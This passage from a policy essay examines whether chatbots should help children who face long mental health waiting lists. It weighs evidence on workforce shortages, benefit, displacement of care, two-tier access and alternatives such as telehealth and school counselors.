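Children often wait months for mental health care. Powell cites a recent report by the Association for Behavioral Healthcare, which represents Massachusetts providers, in which young patients waited an average of four months for a first assessment, therapy or medication management. In an earlier survey by the association, covered by CommonWealth Beacon, children seeking ongoing outpatient treatment waited an average of 15.3 weeks, so waits show little sign of improving. Waits are even longer in England's public system. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026) counts 550,610 young people waiting in November 2025, 30 percent of them for more than two years.

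HRSA, the federal agency that tracks the health workforce, expects American shortages to last. Its *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025) gives a national average wait of 48 days for patients of all ages and projects supply and demand for 2038, measured in full-time jobs. The last column shows the projection if demand rises and access to care improves.

| Occupation | Projected shortage in 2038 | Share of demand met | Share met if demand and access rise |
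|---|---|---|---|
| Child and adolescent psychiatrists | 7,030 | 61% | 36% |
| Psychologists (all ages) | 99,840 | 48% | 37% |
| Mental health counselors (all ages) | 99,780 | 55% | 38% |
| School counselors | 39,680 | 80% | – |
| Child, family and school social workers | None (surplus of 5,860) | 103% | 86% |

Forecasts this far ahead are rough, but the shortage of child psychiatrists is large under every assumption. Totals for all ages probably understate the shortage for children, because many clinicians don't treat them. In a New Hampshire survey from late 2022, reported by Connecticut Public (2024), nearly 90 percent of clinicians saw adults, half saw teenagers and fewer than a third saw children. Rural counties were also more likely than urban ones to have no psychologist in 2021 (45 percent compared with 16 percent).

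### The argument and its first two premises

The argument for chatbots has four premises:

1. Many children who need mental health care go without it.
2. A chatbot can reach them.
3. It would do them more good than what they would otherwise get.
4. It would not displace better care.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should want chatbots offered to at least some children. The claims about need and reach are much easier to defend than those about benefit and displacement.

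A skeptic can agree that many children go without care but deny that a lack of therapists is the main cause. Most parents in the household survey who reported an unmet need didn't cite difficulty getting treatment, and teenagers also give other reasons. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* lists the main reasons that depressed 12- to 17-year-olds gave for going without treatment they wanted: 87 percent thought they should cope on their own, 63 percent worried about what people would think, 57 percent worried about privacy, and 54 percent doubted that treatment would help. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie* reports that only 42.4 percent of the 1.5 million depressed adolescents who went untreated in 2024 thought they needed treatment.

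Defenders of chatbots can reply that a shortage also discourages people from seeking treatment. A mother who has heard about the four-month wait may never call a clinic, and might then give some other reason for her son's lack of treatment. Defenders can also reply that her son, who thinks he should cope on his own, might type to a chatbot before he would talk to a stranger in an office. But that would be just as true if there were plenty of therapists, so it is a different argument. Teenagers' worries about privacy also add little to the case for chatbots, because a therapist owes them far stronger confidentiality than a chatbot company does.

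Chatbots do reach teenagers, including many in serious trouble. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports that a quarter of the nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 surveyed in England and Wales had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The share was 38 percent among victims of serious violence and 44 percent among those who had committed it.

But teenagers mostly use general-purpose chatbots, which weren't designed to treat them. American families can't yet get an authorized therapy chatbot for a child, and many parents would refuse one. Technology also tends to reach some families better than others. Raman Baweja, who led the Penn State study, found that racial and ethnic gaps in care persisted even as telehealth expanded, and warns against "simply assuming technology creates access for all".

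However, a company could put a proven therapy chatbot on millions of phones much faster than universities could train psychiatrists, so the lack of a suitable product may be temporary for 16-year-olds. A seven-year-old will still need an adult to do most of the typing, as the parents who used Pat did.

### What the child would otherwise get

Whether a chatbot would do more good than the alternative depends on the chatbot, the child and the alternative. One example is a 15-year-old girl with moderate depression who has just joined a four-month waiting list.

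She might get no professional help in the meantime. Her parents, a friend or a teacher may still support her, and depression sometimes lifts without treatment. But four months is close to half a school year, and she could fall behind, lose friends or become suicidal before a professional sees her.

She might use a general-purpose chatbot without supervision, and it could well make her feel better for an evening. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who talked with a chatbot felt better afterward than people who spent the same time writing in a journal. Longer use looks less promising. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional issues or politics with AI for a month. Those who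 discussed emotional issues ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

That difference is too small for most people to notice. The trial compared two kinds of AI conversation, so it doesn't show that either was worse than no conversation. Neither experiment tested a treatment for depressed teenagers. Still, if talking to a chatbot about feelings were a useful treatment by itself, a month of it should have had better results than a month of talking to one about politics. For this girl, the larger worry is that she will hint at suicide one night and the chatbot will miss it. Her parents may also stop looking for a therapist because she seems to have someone to talk to.

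A supervised therapy chatbot would probably be the best of the three for her. Adults who used Therabot while staff read the messages improved more than adults on a waiting list, and a 15-year-old with the same supervision could plausibly get some of that benefit. But supervision takes clinicians' time, which the system lacks.

Supervising a chatbot may take clinicians much less time than providing therapy. At ten seconds a message, a clinician could read everything the average Therabot user wrote in about 43 minutes, while eight 50-minute therapy sessions take 400 minutes. A clinician could therefore read the messages of about nine patients in the time needed to treat one, or four or five if reading the chatbot's replies doubled the work. Phone calls to worried parents would reduce the gain further. On these figures, supervised chatbots could let clinicians serve many more patients, though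 a county would still need access to clinicians, perhaps remotely.

Critics can object that this ranking is mostly guesswork, since researchers have barely tested generative therapy chatbots on children, and that one preventable death outweighs many small improvements in mood. Defenders can answer that some children also die while waiting for a therapist, and that demanding perfect evidence harms them. Both points are sound, but how much each matters depends on the child. A supervised therapy chatbot is probably better than nothing for an older teenager with mild or moderate depression. An unsupervised general-purpose chatbot may help with ordinary stress but could easily be worse than nothing for a suicidal teenager. There is almost no evidence about how either kind affects a seven-year-old.

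The argument from shortage is weakest when it relies on the reach of one product and the benefits of another. General-purpose chatbots reach millions of children today, but the best evidence of benefit comes from a supervised therapy chatbot that families can't get, so no single product now has both the reach and the evidence.

### Replacing care or adding to it

A chatbot that helps a child a little could still leave her worse off if it kept her from seeing a therapist who would have helped much more. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

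Several findings suggest that people use chatbots alongside care. In RAND's youth survey, those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for advice. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, found that some participants used the companion to help them stick to treatment or to fill in between therapy sessions. Others used it to gradually reduce their need for therapy, which could mean recovery or giving up treatment too early. The study also cites earlier reports of people who replaced their therapist with a companion or lost interest in finding one.

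Chatbots may also replace conversations with friends and family. Hopelab cites a 2026 report in which nearly half of the teenagers who used AI for emotional support turned to it more often than to people in their lives. Some of those teenagers may have had nobody else to talk to.

Many young people get no professional care that a chatbot could replace. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) found that 53 percent of teenagers with a diagnosed condition were getting no support. About half of these were on a waiting list, and more than a third were not waiting for support. A chatbot couldn't replace treatment for those who weren't waiting, though it might make them less likely to seek it.

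Clinics could test this by offering a supervised chatbot to a random half of the families on their waiting lists and counting how many in each half came to their first appointment. Suppose 80 of every 100 families without the chatbot came, but only 65 with it. The researchers would then have to examine the children who stayed away. If they had recovered, the chatbot would have freed appointments for others, but if they were still depressed, it would have taken the place of care they needed.

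### Who gets the software and who gets the clinician

Insurers and governments could replace therapists with chatbots on a much larger scale than individual families could. A state that can't find enough therapists for children on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, might count a cheap app as treatment and stop recruiting. Poorer children would then get the app, while children whose parents can pay would still see a therapist.

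Ability to pay already affects who gets care. More than a quarter of independent psychotherapy providers in Massachusetts accept only cash, according to the Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *Examination of Payments for Behavioral Health Care Services* (2026). HRSA reports that only 46 percent of psychiatrists nationwide took new Medicaid patients in 2017. Burnett, quoted by Newswav, was concerned that gaps in children's care were larger for uninsured households and those on Medicaid. But families on Medicaid don't always wait longer. In an earlier Association for Behavioral Healthcare survey of home and community services in Massachusetts, they waited up to 20.5 weeks, while privately insured families waited up to 26.5.

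Reliance on AI may already follow a similar pattern. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in which those with money problems or little support from family and community were more likely to rely on AI for emotional or social support. AJMC reported that in RAND's survey, Black youth were more likely than others to use chatbots for mental health advice every month. Lower-income parents are also more accepting of such use. These findings suggest who would be affected first if insurers began to substitute chatbots for better care, though they don't show that chatbots have already taken these young people out of such care.

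Defenders of chatbots can reasonably reply that a boy on Medicaid who would otherwise get no care isn't harmed because a richer boy has a therapist, and that withholding a useful chatbot from him for the sake of equality would leave him worse off. But this holds only if he would otherwise get no care. Once an insurer can count an app as care, it has less reason to pay for the therapist he might have had next year.

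Policymakers could reduce this risk without banning chatbots. They could forbid insurers to count chatbots when showing that they have enough mental health providers, and require clinics to keep a child's place on the waiting list while the child uses one. Without such rules, two-tier care seems a more serious risk than individual families giving up their search for a therapist, because a family can start looking again but can't easily restore a service that its insurer has stopped funding.

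### Why parents ranked cost and waiting lower

Parents in the Harvard survey put cost, scheduling and waiting time below their other main concerns. Access may still matter to them, though, and they may still see the therapist shortage as a reasonable argument for chatbots.

Other evidence suggests that parents do care about price. Families with a child who has behavioral health problems are 60 percent more likely than other families to face a high financial burden, according to UCSF (2025). Families paid $2.9 billion out of pocket for children's behavioral care in 2022, and Lurie Children's *Behavioral Health Spending Spikes to 40% of All Children's Health Expenditures* (2025) reports that these out-of-pocket costs have risen more than twice as fast as those for other medical care.

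Parents may instead see accuracy as a condition that a service must meet before convenience matters. Most airline passengers would rate safety above price, yet they usually choose flights by price because they assume every airline is safe enough. If they doubted one airline's safety, a cheap ticket wouldn't tempt them. Parents may likewise see no value in getting an unreliable diagnosis quickly from a chatbot.

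*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025), a study of people's intentions to seek help from each, offers some support for this. It concludes that accessibility and affordability make people consider AI, but that its emotional credibility, reliability and personalization determine whether they use it. A simpler explanation may be that parents assume a chatbot will be cheap and immediately available, and so focus their concern on the things they doubt.

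A choice experiment could show whether parents treat accuracy as a requirement or only give it more weight than other factors. Researchers would describe imaginary services for a depressed child and ask parents whether they would use each one. They would randomly vary how often the service's diagnosis agrees with a panel of specialists, how long the family must wait, and what the service costs. The percentages below are invented to show what each interpretation predicts.

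| Accuracy | Wait | Would use it, if waiting matters little | Would use it, if accuracy is a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Four months | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | None | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | Four months | 60% | 45% |
| 90% | None | 65% | 75% |

If waiting matters little to parents, removing the wait would add about 5 points whether the service is accurate or inaccurate. If parents care about the wait only when a service is accurate, removing it would add 30 points to an accurate service and nothing to an inaccurate one. The researchers would compare the gain for an accurate service with the gain for an inaccurate one, then do the same for cost.

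The experiment would not need to be very large. If 500 parents each judged eight services, each row would have about 1,000 answers. The margin of error on the difference between the gains would be about 6 points, or somewhat more because one parent's answers tend to resemble each other. That would be small enough to distinguish a 30-point difference from no difference.

If hardly any parents would choose a service with 60 percent accuracy, a shorter wait would have little effect on their choices under either interpretation. The researchers should therefore add intermediate levels, such as 70 and 80 percent, and examine each parent's answers separately. A parent who requires a minimum accuracy would consider the wait only once accuracy reaches that minimum. Because the minimum will vary between parents, the average could change gradually with accuracy even if every parent had a sharp cutoff.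 The sample should also include enough parents whose child is currently on a waiting list, since other parents may underestimate how much a wait would bother them.

### Other ways to shorten the wait

The argument from shortage often compares a chatbot with nothing, but governments and clinics have other ways to reach children.

Schools are an obvious place to start, because most children are already there. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, a state commission on children's services names schools and pediatric primary care among the essential places for families to get help. But the evidence on schools is only suggestive. AJMC's *Adolescents Saw Mental Health Gains After School Reopened Post Pandemic* (2025) reports that children's mental health diagnoses rose by 25 percent with school closures and fell after reopening. Counselors may have contributed to the recovery, but so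 may friends, routine and the easing of the pandemic. Schools would also have to find the staff, and HRSA already projects a shortage of nearly 40,000 school counselors.

Pediatricians can treat some children themselves if a mental health clinician works in the same practice. HRSA cites extensive research on the benefits of this arrangement but reports that insurance rules, limited training and awkward workflows have kept it from spreading.

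Telehealth can expand quickly. It grew from less than 1 percent of outpatient behavioral health visits before the pandemic to 40 percent between March and August 2020. A teenager in a county without a psychologist can see one by video, and HRSA cites evidence that the quality is good. But a therapist can treat only about as many patients by video as in person, so telehealth mainly spreads the existing supply more evenly. Young children and poorer families may also find it harder to use.

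Clinics can ease the shortage by training people to deliver one specific treatment. A Texas research network has created Activ8, an eight-week program that involves caregivers and encourages depressed teenagers to return to rewarding activities. The network trains and certifies the staff, who lead the sessions by video. Children's Health, a Texas hospital system, reports that the program is still collecting data, so its results aren't known yet. Activ8 offers the same kind of treatment as the GPT-4o chatbot for depressed young people described earlier, but a person leads it.

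Better pay would help with several of these remedies. In the Association for Behavioral Healthcare's survey of home and community services for children, 35 percent of positions were vacant, and the association named those vacancies as the main cause of the delays. More training places won't fill these jobs if graduates can earn more by taking only patients who pay cash.

Children in crisis need faster help. Axios' *Mass. bottleneck for mental health patients in ERs shrinks, but problems persist* (2026) reports that mobile crisis teams from Massachusetts community centers have kept tens of thousands of people of all ages out of emergency rooms since 2023, according to the head of the centers' association. Unlike a chatbot, these teams can come to a suicidal teenager's home.

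Long waits can also fall within a few years. In Scotland, the number of young patients who had waited more than a year for mental health treatment fell from over 2,200 in late 2021 to 128 by September 2025, according to figures cited by the Royal College of Psychiatrists. Those figures don't show what caused the fall or how good the treatment was. Nine in ten patients were being seen within 17 weeks, but that is about as long as the average wait in Massachusetts, so even a much improved system can leave a depressed teenager waiting for months.
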